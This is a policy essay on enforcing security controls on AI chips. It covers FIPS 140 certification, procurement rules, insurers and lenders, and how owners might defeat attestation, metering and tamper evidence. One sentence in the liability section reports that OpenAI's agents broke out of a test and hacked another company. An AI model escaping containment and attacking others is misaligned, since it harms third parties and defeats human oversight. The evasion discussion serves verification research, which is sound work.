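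The certified security in cinema media blocks and postage meters protects an outsider from the device's operator, as a compute meter would. Operators accept this because the outsider controls something they need. A cinema without an approved media block gets no films, and a business with an unapproved meter cannot use it to pay postage. An AI company that already has its chips needs much less from a regulator, unless the law lets the regulator withhold something the company needs.

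Foreign companies seek certificates too. Canada's government accepts them, and Japan runs its own programme based on the related international standard. Beijing JN TASS received a US certificate in November 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows that Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision have applied. US law largely bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision's surveillance equipment, so Hikvision presumably wants the certificate for other customers. The list also includes medical companies such as Philips and ZOLL, but they may want certificates in order to sell to the federal government, which runs hospitals and buys medical devices.

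### What testing found and what it cost

NIST's figures from the programme's early years show that laboratories found security flaws in almost half of the modules they tested and about a quarter of the algorithm implementations, even though manufacturers knew their products would be checked. Manufacturers had to fix the flaws to get a certificate, so customers got better products even if they never read the test reports. But the figures are more than twenty years old, and today's manufacturers often start from a library that somebody else has already certified.

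Certification is expensive for a small company. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, including preparation and consultants. Laboratories set their own prices, so there is no standard fee.

Much of the delay has come from the queue for certification. The programme began accepting FIPS 140-3 products in September 2020 but had certified only 19 by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through the process. NIST responded with two-year interim certificates for products that had been waiting since before 2024. *The NCCoE’s Automation of the CMVP* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, described these certificates as giving "reduced assurance", because the reviewers examined the products less rigorously.

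One of Amazon's security modules spent at least 377 days in the government's queue, ending in June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from a project that tracks security certificates. The module waited 329 days for its review to start, and the review and corrections then took 48 days. An older Google module was in the queue for at least 1,177 days, but sec-certs shows that it spent 721 of them in the final stage, where Google may have caused the delay.

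The queue has since become much shorter. Judging by the certificate numbers, the programme issued about 490 certificates in the first eleven months of 2026. NVIDIA's module for Vera, the central processor in its newest AI systems, entered the queue on 21 August and got its certificate on 23 November. Even so, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that innovation is outpacing the capacity of manufacturers, laboratories and reviewers. They propose replacing some written reports with test evidence that a computer can check.

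Manufacturers also have to repeat some of this work when the standard changes. On 21 September 2026, the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list. Agencies can keep those products in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. The active list had more than 1,000 modules in April and 771 on 4 December, despite the many new certificates. If both counts are right, roughly 600 modules or more left the list between those dates.

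The change mainly reduced the choice for new purchases. It did not force anyone to switch off equipment, and a historical certificate is not a revoked one. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison also warned defence contractors that historical certificates would weaken their evidence in an audit. Allison works for CIQ, which sells software with newer certificates and so benefits if contractors take the warning seriously.

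### Why certification can discourage patching

A certificate applies to a particular version of a module. If the manufacturer fixes a bug, the new version may not have a certificate until a laboratory and the programme have processed the change. NIST acknowledges that federal users must then choose between certified software with a known flaw and repaired software without a certificate. NIST has a faster track for urgent fixes, but a company can still release a patch sooner than it can certify one.

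FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, decided that patching should usually take priority over keeping a certificate. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) gave the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in a popular encryption library that let attackers read data from a server's memory. A cloud company that waited months to fix such a bug would keep its certificate but leave its customers exposed. FedRAMP's *Focusing on Delivery* (2025) announced the approval of a policy that lets companies use an "update stream", meaning later versions of a module that once passed validation.

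The 2026 rules keep this approach. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires cloud services with Class D approval to use either certified modules or their update streams. Under the equivalent rule, some other providers "MAY" do so but are not required to. New algorithms do not qualify as updates, since no laboratory has tested them in that module. After two decades without waivers, part of the federal government has relaxed the rule because strict compliance was making systems less secure.

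AI chips would have the same problem, because NVIDIA regularly updates their firmware and drivers. A purchasing rule could require the hardware to be certified once and allow later firmware from the same company. This would probably satisfy a federal agency that already trusts NVIDIA to fix bugs. A rival state would have more reason to object, because someone could easily use an unexamined update to weaken a control after inspectors had approved it.

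### Certified products that failed

In early 2010, Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim had to deal with a flaw in encrypted USB drives that held FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. The German security firm SySS had found that a program on the user's PC checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message, which was always the same, whatever the password. SySS wrote a small tool that sent this message and opened the drive without a correct password. The encryption was sound, and NIST initially thought the fault lay in the unlocking software, outside the module it had certified.

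That explanation was probably correct, but it would not have helped someone who had lost a drive. NIST still warns that certification gives "no assurance" that a product uses its certified module correctly. A manufacturer can also call a product "FIPS compliant" because it believes the product meets the standard, even if no laboratory has checked. Buyers therefore need to ask for the certificate number and check that it covers the exact version on sale.

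The failure at the German chipmaker Infineon in 2017 was more serious because it was inside certified devices. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic examined how Infineon's software library generated RSA keys. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it. To save time, the library built every prime from the same formula:

prime = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

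Here *M* is a fixed product of small primes, which an attacker knows. Only *k* and *a* vary, which left far too few possible primes. In one of the smaller key sizes, a 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness. The attacker needed only the public key, which people share freely. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, a common size, would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or less than four days on 10,000 cores.

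The library was used in Trusted Platform Modules and in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. A weak key still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a test that compares outputs with the right answers is unlikely to detect the weakness. The researchers found it by looking for patterns across many keys. A different kind of failure, a weakness in the approved standard itself, mainly affects whether foreign governments trust American standards.

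When someone reports a flaw in a certified module, NIST normally removes identifying details and forwards the report to the laboratory that tested the module. That laboratory knows the product but has a reason to defend its work. NIST takes part in the final judgement and can remove the module from the active list. For AI chips, having a second laboratory review such reports would be sensible, particularly if an intelligence agency might have a motive to hide the flaw.

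### Federal rules that already reach AI chips

FIPS 140 came to apply to AI chips without anyone rewriting it for them. Once GPUs began to encrypt customers' data, federal agencies that relied on this encryption needed it to come from a certified module. The H100 was on a list of products under test from 25 August 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), and received its certificate eleven months later. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives its security level as 2.

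By then the H100 had been on sale for nearly four years and NVIDIA had released newer generations. No Blackwell GPU seems to have a certificate yet, and none appears in the applications NIST listed publicly on 30 November 2026, though nine applicants had kept theirs private. AMD's recent certificates are for security processors in its PC and server chips. If a purchasing rule allowed only certified AI chips today, agencies might have to buy old ones.

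Other federal rules set security terms for whole systems or data centres:

- The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, tells the Defense Department to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI systems it buys. The framework is to become part of its contracts and must deal with tampering, theft and risks in the supply chain. The act leaves the technical details to the department.
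- FedRAMP applies when an agency rents AI chips through a cloud company. It covers access, monitoring, encryption and the security of the building, among other things.
- The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, to be written by defence and intelligence agencies together with NIST. A month later NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. That work concerns models and the software around them more than the chips.

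NVIDIA's AI Factory for Government, unveiled in Washington in October 2025, is a reference design for agencies and regulated industries. NVIDIA's *Hardware Infrastructure* describes its hardware root of trust, attestation and protected processing across several GPUs. A government wants these features as a customer because they keep its data safe from a cloud company's staff. None of the federal purchasing rules above requires a chip to count its operations or prove its location to an outsider. The Action Plan mentions location checks, but as a way to enforce export controls.

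Governments can also use purchasing standards in export law. The short-lived export framework of January 2025 would have required some foreign data centres to meet FedRAMP's "High" security standard before they could receive large numbers of American chips. The US government had already written that standard for its own suppliers, so officials did not have to create a new one.

### Federal spending and the hyperscalers

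The US government is a small customer by the AI industry's standards. It spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 per cent of it on existing systems, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), for a total of roughly $740 billion.

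This leaves around $20 billion for new systems, less than 3 per cent of the $740 billion the four companies plan to spend. The comparison is rough, because the companies' figure includes buildings and power equipment, while the government's includes software and staff. Agencies also rent some computing that the hyperscalers have already paid for. Even the whole federal technology budget is only about a seventh of the companies' planned spending.

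A small share of the market can be enough to get a vendor to comply when compliance is cheap. If certification costs $200,000 and an H100 sells for $25,000, the revenue from eight chips covers it. NVIDIA would need very few federal customers to justify the expense, and it could then advertise the certificate to banks and hospitals. The same reasoning applies to a tamper-evident coating or a better root of trust, which other buyers might also like, so a federal rule could probably get such features into a whole product line.

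A government purchasing rule would have less effect on whether other customers use security controls on AI chips. Windows has long had a "FIPS mode" that restricts it to approved cryptography, but the setting is off by default, and in 2014 Microsoft stopped recommending it to customers who had no regulatory need for it. Amazon and Microsoft also run separate cloud regions for government work, so they could switch on a compute meter there and leave it off in the clusters that train the largest commercial models.

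Congress has written a purchasing rule that is harder for companies to confine to their government sales. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, even in parts of its business unrelated to the government. A similar rule for AI chips could require every federal cloud supplier to enable a hardware control in all its data centres.

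A supplier can avoid government purchasing rules by refusing to sell to the government. Replacing Huawei equipment was a nuisance for most American companies, but they could buy alternatives. A control that limited or exposed the training of frontier models would affect the business the hyperscalers are spending most of their money on. The Defense Department's main cloud contract, awarded to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022, has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years. Amazon plans to spend more than that on its infrastructure every three weeks. Meta, which buys AI chips mainly for its own use, would have even less to lose by giving up government sales.

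## Whether insurers and lenders can enforce a hardware standard

A company that builds data centres can turn down government contracts, but it usually wants insurance and often needs loans. Supporters of the market route therefore hope that insurers and lenders could have enough influence where government buyers don't. An insurer might charge less to cover chips that attest, or refuse to cover chips that don't. Insurers have helped spread safety standards before, although the best-known successes also needed a law.

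### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Insurance can make people less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, setting premiums by individual risk, inspecting the premises, and refusing claims from customers who ignored agreed precautions. Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in a Cato Institute article that government regulators have no general advantage in information and no pay linked to performance, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money.

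Critics reply that these measures mostly undo the carelessness that insurance causes. The measures should therefore be judged against having no insurance at all, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to research that Trout cites, American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer, but they were already safer drivers than most. Pollution insurance seems to reduce large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes makes it worse.

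An insurer can enforce a hardware control under these conditions:

- The insurer pays when the control is missing and something goes wrong.
- It can check that the customer has the control and keeps it switched on.
- It knows roughly how much the control reduces losses.
- The customer cannot easily buy cover elsewhere or do without it.

Attestation would make compliance easy to check, and a FIPS 140 certificate would show that a laboratory had tested the hardware. But neither exposes the insurer to losses that would give it a reason to enforce the standard.

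### Steam boilers and ships

In the 1850s, American steam boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. Many factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two. Hartford opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people, and sold inspection and insurance together.

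In January 1871, Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and reported 431 defects, 163 of which they considered dangerous, according to HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), which reposts a report from the time. Two years earlier, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* had printed the company's statement that only one of its 2,500 boilers had been damaged that month, and only slightly. Owners who paid for inspections may have been more careful anyway, so the low damage rate does not prove that inspections prevented explosions, but finding 163 dangerous defects in a month must have prevented some.

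Hartford also wrote standards. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates the first set to 1888, and the boiler makers' association later adopted them. But an owner could still run a bad boiler without insurance. After an accident in 1906, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) helped draft a short set of rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes resistance to the full Boiler Code of 1914 from some manufacturers, who opposed limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers, who wanted different inspection rules.

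Hartford contributed to the 1914 code, which more than 100 countries now use, according to Operations Engineer's *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety* (2014). ASME says volunteer experts still write and revise it. When California drafted boiler safety orders based on the code, two insurers had seats on the Los Angeles sub-committee. Insurers created the inspectors and the early standards, and the law then applied to owners who had never bought a policy. This process took about 40 years, even though a boiler explosion usually wrecked the owner's own property and an inspector could see a cracked plate.

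Shipping has a similar history. In 1760, customers of Lloyd's coffee house in London, where marine insurers did business, set up a society to record the condition of ships. Its successor, Lloyd's Register, is one of several classification societies that inspect ships against published rules. A ship without approval from a recognised society has trouble getting insurance or cargo. The societies share a weakness with FIPS laboratories, because the shipowner pays for the inspection and can switch to another society.

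Treaties now support this private system. The main convention on safety at sea requires ships to meet a recognised society's structural rules. A 1969 convention on oil pollution makes tanker owners liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and requires insurance for any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo. Member states must apply the insurance rule to every such tanker that uses their ports, even those registered in countries that never joined. Insurers started the inspections, but the treaties made it much harder for owners to avoid them. An AI agreement could copy the port rule only if it controlled access to something every chip owner needs, such as new chips.

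### Chip cards and the 2015 liability shift

The United States switched to payment cards with security chips without a legal mandate or the involvement of an insurer. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would change who paid for certain kinds of fraud. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss. After that, a shop had to pay if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal that could read it. In many other countries, governments had pushed for the switch to chip cards.

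The new rule got most shops to install the hardware. According to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, the number of shops and other locations accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 to more than 3.5 million, about three quarters of US storefronts. Payments made with a chip card at a working chip reader rose from less than 5 per cent of in-person credit and debit payments in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022.

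The effect on fraud is less clear. PaymentsJournal's *Counterfeit Fraud Down 76% Since America's Switch to Chip Cards* (2018) credited the chips with a large fall in fraud. But Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, used central-bank data on debit cards and found no lasting fall on the networks run by companies such as Visa and Mastercard. The table gives Kansas City Fed estimates of counterfeit fraud, in cents per $100 of in-person debit purchases.

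| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally ask for a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Networks that traditionally ask for a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

In Australia and France the 2021 figure was about 0.1 cents. One likely reason for the difference is that American cards kept their magnetic stripe. A criminal could copy the stripe onto a fake card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal would read the stripe instead. The 76 per cent fall could still be accurate for shops that had upgraded, if criminals moved to shops that had not.

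The rule did more to shift fraud losses than to reduce them. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of the losses soon after the change. By 2021, merchants on the Visa-type debit networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud of all kinds, while card issuers lost 4.3 cents.

Some merchants decided that a new terminal would cost more than the fraud. Fuel stations had until 2017 to upgrade, but the networks extended the deadline to 2020 because replacing card readers in pumps was slow and expensive, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*.

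A cloud company could use similar contract terms for AI chips. It might agree to pay for a stolen model if its own servers could not attest, but leave the customer to bear the loss if the customer had turned attestation off. These terms would suit model theft, where both sides can see the loss and already have a contract, but they would not help people outside the contract. Like the magnetic stripe on a payment card, an AI chip that keeps working normally after failing attestation gives an attacker an easy way around the check.

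### What cyber insurance has achieved

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because the insured risk involves computers and an intelligent attacker. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers raised their prices and began asking for offline backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). This gave customers a good reason to adopt both.

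Insurers often had to rely on customers' own statements about their security. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a policy it had sold to an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers concluded that the authentication protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Regular attestation could expose a similar gap in a GPU fleet before the customer pays a premium.

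Research on whether insurers improve cybersecurity is not very encouraging. Trout cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, which found that new data and technology had barely changed insurers' behaviour. A 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers sometimes made matters worse by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information out of sight. An insurer saves money when its customer avoids liability, even if just as many people are harmed.

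This could be a problem for attestation, since a log showing that a data centre ignored failed checks would help anyone suing it. An insurer might therefore prefer that no such log exist. Trout proposes clearer and stricter liability as a remedy. If victims can claim without proving negligence, hiding evidence of it saves the insurer much less, and preventing accidents becomes the better investment.

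Cyber insurers also limit what they can lose. Most policies have small limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, according to Trout, although a few large insurers write bigger policies and invest in modelling and prevention. The industry has begun to pool its loss data, which should help insurers learn which controls work. No comparable record exists for AI chips, so an insurer offering a discount for attestation today would largely be guessing how much it reduces losses.

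### How much a tracker would save

If a chip is worth $30,000 and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the expected loss is $30 a year. A tracker that halved the chance of theft would save the insurer $15 a year on average, so the insurer could take up to $15 off the annual premium. The theft rate is an assumption, and it may be lower in a well-guarded data centre.

An owner of 100,000 chips would save $1.5 million a year. Running a software-only location scheme for several years is estimated to cost under $1 million, so a cheap tracker might pay for itself in a large fleet. But $15 a chip would be a weak incentive. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the owner earns $15 from a chip in seven and a half hours, so a tracker that wrongly stopped each chip for eight hours a year would cost more than it saved.

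Smuggling causes the owner no loss, so an insurer that covers a fleet against theft has a reason to find missing chips but no reason to object when the owner sells them to someone who is not allowed to have them. The buyer who sent 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China, for example, had no theft to report.

A lender cares more about where the chips are. In August 2023 CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, announced a $2.3 billion loan secured on NVIDIA chips. If a borrower stops paying, the lender needs to find the chips and sell them before newer models make them much less valuable. Chips that the borrower has secretly sent to China are almost worthless as collateral, so lenders and export officials both want to know where the chips are. Fleet monitoring software could provide some of this information if the loan contract required it.

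Car loans show how far lenders may go. Some American lenders require car buyers with poor credit to accept a GPS tracker and a device that prevents the engine from starting after a missed payment. Borrowers agree because they have few other ways to get a car. A GPU-rental company that needs a loan to buy its chips might be in a similar position, whereas a hyperscaler can usually borrow on its general credit without pledging particular chips. Lenders are therefore most likely to influence smaller companies. That influence would still be useful against smuggling, but it would not extend to the largest training clusters and would end when the borrower repaid the loan.

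### Harm to other people

An insurance premium reflects only the harm that the customer can be made to pay for, however accurate the insurer's data. Suppose a cluster has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of running a model that does $1 billion of damage to strangers, which is an expected harm of $10,000 a year. If the law does not make the cluster's owner liable, the insurer pays nothing and leaves the premium unchanged. A hardware control that halved the risk would then save the public $5,000 a year but save the insurer nothing. If courts would make the owner pay in one case out of ten, the insurer would save $500 a year.

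Insurance would also leave most of the harm from a catastrophe uncovered. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Suppose an AI developer is fully liable for a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer can lose only $20 billion, so its expected payment is $2 million a year. The other 98 per cent falls on the developer until it goes bankrupt, and then on the victims or the government.

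Insurers could still help guard against catastrophes. A $20 billion claim could threaten an insurer's survival, so an insurer that covered losses that large would probably examine the customer closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get disproportionate attention. But insurers tend to leave the market when faced with a new kind of catastrophe. They did not cover nuclear power plants at first, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 2001. Governments had to step in before insurers offered cover and started to model the risks.

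Some insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies, while specialist insurers are selling cover for them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses them has little reason to inspect a customer's AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the specialist where Trout works, insures AI agents and promotes a standard for them called AIUC-1. The standard is about how companies build and manage agents, and meeting it is very different from proving what a chip is running.

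Trout doubts that the market alone will produce adequate catastrophe cover, and proposes that governments require the major AI developers to buy it. The requirement would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. No developer could meet the requirement solely through an insurer of its own. Trout works for a company in the industry that would benefit, although the company did not fund the research.

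A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, might enforce hardware controls well. If five developers shared the cost of one another's disasters, each would want proof that the other four were taking precautions, and a trusted execution environment might eventually provide some of that proof without exposing their models. But the developers would join because a law required it, and that law would not apply to a laboratory in a rival state, whose government can pay for losses itself.

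### The SAFE AI Act and other liability bills

Congress is considering changes to who pays when AI harms other people. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their draft SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but not liability to victims. The draft text came out on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

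Other lawmakers have similar plans. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both the makers and users of advanced models. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls there for legislation.

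A liability clause like the one in the SAFE AI Act would make a developer's insurance premium reflect some of the harm it could cause to third parties, but it would not necessarily create demand for hardware controls. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July, every chip involved may be genuine, correctly located and running approved firmware. An insurer worried about such a claim would learn more from testing the model and checking how the developer contains it than from inspecting the chips. Hardware evidence would be more useful if a chip could prove which safety tests a model had passed, or that a developer had kept a training run within agreed limits. Chips cannot yet do either reliably for a large cluster.

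## Whether commercial chip security holds against the chip's owner

An insurer, export official or arms inspector who accepted a signed report from an AI developer's chips would be relying on hardware that the developer owns and can take apart. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but when it is used to control AI use, the users themselves may be the attackers.

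NVIDIA's documentation shows how much these two aims differ. It describes a set-up for AI labs that run their models on machines in someone else's data centre. The design treats the company that owns the machines as untrusted, but the lab's own software and administrators as trusted. This suits a lab that is worried about the machines' owner, but a regulator would be worried about the lab.

### Firms, well-funded groups and states

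Ansari sorts possible attackers into three classes. The first is companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting rule. They would mostly work through software, for example by altering firmware or disguising a training run as another kind of computing. Signed firmware and secure boot already deal with much of this. A company also has to keep its staff quiet. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering part of the FlexHEG proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees and a small number of chips. They also mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees.

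Well-funded groups outside government, working in a country that tolerates them, could physically attack the hardware, though only on selected chips. Ansari thinks this is a problem for the design that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that resisting physical attacks takes extra space and power, and 40,000 transistors per block seems to leave little room for that protection.

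States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. The more serious danger is that a state plants a flaw during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it. A treaty might give states the opportunity to do this, because rival states would want to take part in designing the hardware.

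Technical change helps both attackers and defenders. The equipment for inspecting and modifying chips is getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and hidden flaws get harder to find as chips become more complex. But that complexity also makes it harder for an attacker to find the right target. Companies also replace AI chips after about three years, so designers regularly get a chance to fix known weaknesses.

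### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker could afford to break it. Ansari has the more modest goal of tamper-evident hardware, which should make cheating cost companies and private groups more than complying, and should ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces.

Random inspection makes this goal more realistic. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips in a cluster. An inspector who examines *n* chips at random has a chance of about 1 − 0.99^*n* of detecting the tampering, which is 95 per cent for 300 chips. If the inspector would recognise only half of the altered chips, the chance falls to 78 per cent, and examining 600 chips brings it back to 95.

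An owner who had altered only ten chips would escape the 300-chip inspection 97 per cent of the time. This hardly matters for a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but it is a serious weakness if the aim is to protect a secret. Petrie and Aarne note that a thief might need to break into only one device to steal a model.

Tamper evidence also deters only owners who mind getting caught. A state that decided to break a treaty openly would not care about broken seals, and could put thousands of experts to work on its chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore think tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, but not to guarantee what it will do. To guarantee that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before an attacker could take control of it.

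Inspectors also need access to the chips, which is a particular problem for the market route. A standards body can specify a seal, but it has no right to enter a data centre to inspect it. A customer, lender or insurer could require access by contract, but only to protect its own interests.

### What chipmakers exclude from their protection

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the protected environments in current processors. AMD's security notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges one such result and says AMD plans no fix because its technology does not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the same research. AMD sometimes does more than it has promised, as in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers firmware updates against a different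 attack that also needs physical access.

NVIDIA claims slightly broader protection. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the protected mode covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but not sophisticated ones. That is reasonable for cloud customers whose data sits in a guarded building, but poorly suited to stopping a smuggler or government that can work on the chip in a laboratory.

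The protected mode could also interfere with metering. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Some metering proposals would reuse those counters. A separate meter could keep the details private and report only a signed total, but somebody would have to pay for it.

NVIDIA has quickly improved the security features its customers do want. By August 2025 a single protected environment could include eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises protection across a whole Vera Rubin rack with little loss of speed. This removes part of the scaling problem Ansari described, although the largest training runs still need many racks.

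### Devices that already resist their owners

For decades, companies have built hardware to resist its owner in cases where the owner's cheating costs them money.

Makers of game consoles often earn little on the machine and much more on the games, so they lose money when owners play pirated copies. If a typical pirate would copy ten $60 games, the protection only has to make piracy cost more than $600. For about a decade after Microsoft released the Xbox One in 2013, nobody published a way to play pirated games on it. But in 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the NVIDIA processor used in Nintendo's Switch. Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold, though it could still ban altered ones from its online service.

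Pay-TV companies had the same incentive. Their subscribers' cards held the keys to the channels, and every pirate card could mean a lost subscription. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent a signal that disabled many altered cards. It also replaced its cards more than once as pirates learned to break them. Console makers and pay-TV companies both paid for the protection because they expected to recover the cost from honest customers.

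A shop buys or rents its payment terminal, but if criminals use it to steal card details, much of the loss falls on banks and cardholders. The card networks and banks therefore want to limit fraud, and they can refuse to process a shop's card payments. The networks require shops to use approved devices for PINs, which erase their keys if someone opens them. Laboratories score each possible attack by the time, skill and equipment it would take, and the terminal has to reach a minimum score. This is close to Ansari's idea of making cheating too expensive, but it has sometimes failed. In 2008 Ross Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues defeated the protection on two certified terminals that were common in Britain.

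The European digital tachograph is the nearest equivalent to a compute meter. It records how long a lorry or coach driver drives, so that inspectors can enforce the daily limit, normally nine hours. The haulier pays for the device and may profit if it records too little. Tired drivers endanger other road users, and law-abiding hauliers lose business to cheats, but no single road user or law-abiding haulier loses enough to justify paying for a secure meter in every lorry.

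The European Union has required digital tachographs in new heavy vehicles since 2006. Approved workshops seal and check them, and officers can read them at the roadside. Some drivers interfered with the motion sensor, so newer models compare its readings with satellite positions. A United Nations agreement extends the rules to many countries outside the EU. Hauliers accept tachographs because they cannot legally operate without them.

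### Which controls on AI chips have a commercial sponsor

These cases suggest asking who would lose money if the owner of an AI chip got around a control.

| Control | Who loses if it fails | Commercial sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of a fleet | The owner, who has misplaced or idle chips | The owner |
| Protection against theft | The owner, the insurer and any lender | All three |
| Proof to a customer that its data and model are safe | The customer, and the cloud company if the customer leaves | Both |
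| Limits that keep cheaper chips out of more profitable markets | The chipmaker | The chipmaker |
| Location checks on an owner who might smuggle | The government that restricted the export | None, unless the chipmaker's exports depend on them |
| Metering against a public limit on training | The public, and states that keep to the limit | None |
| Government licences to operate | The public, and states that keep to the agreement | None |

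An owner who would pay to find a stolen chip may still refuse a location check that could expose smuggling.

Everyone in the transaction gains if the owner cheats on metering. The developer gets a more capable model, the cloud company rents out more hours and the chipmaker sells more chips. Cloud companies count the hours their customers use because they charge for them. If NVIDIA leased its chips and charged for each operation, it would probably build a meter that was hard to cheat, and a regulator could ask to see the readings. But NVIDIA mostly sells its chips outright, and a company that charged by the operation would have no reason to limit how many operations a customer could run.

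Intel sold licences that unlocked extra features on its processors, so it had a reason to stop customers from using those features without paying. It would earn nothing from a government licence that kept a customer's training run below a threshold.

Chipmakers sometimes restrict what owners do with their products. O'Gara and colleagues note that NVIDIA could benefit from enforcing its terms of service, which some customers have breached by connecting large numbers of its gaming cards to train AI. In 2021 NVIDIA sold a gaming card whose software recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, and it offered miners a separate product. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some cases, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had a way around it. A chipmaker will therefore build a limit on a particular use when it has a commercial reason,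 but such a limit may be much weaker than a treaty would need.

### The FlexHEG authors' answer on secure enclosures

FlexHEG's designers do not claim that anyone can already build an enclosure that would stop a state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. As of April 2025, when they wrote, only four products had FIPS 140's highest rating. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

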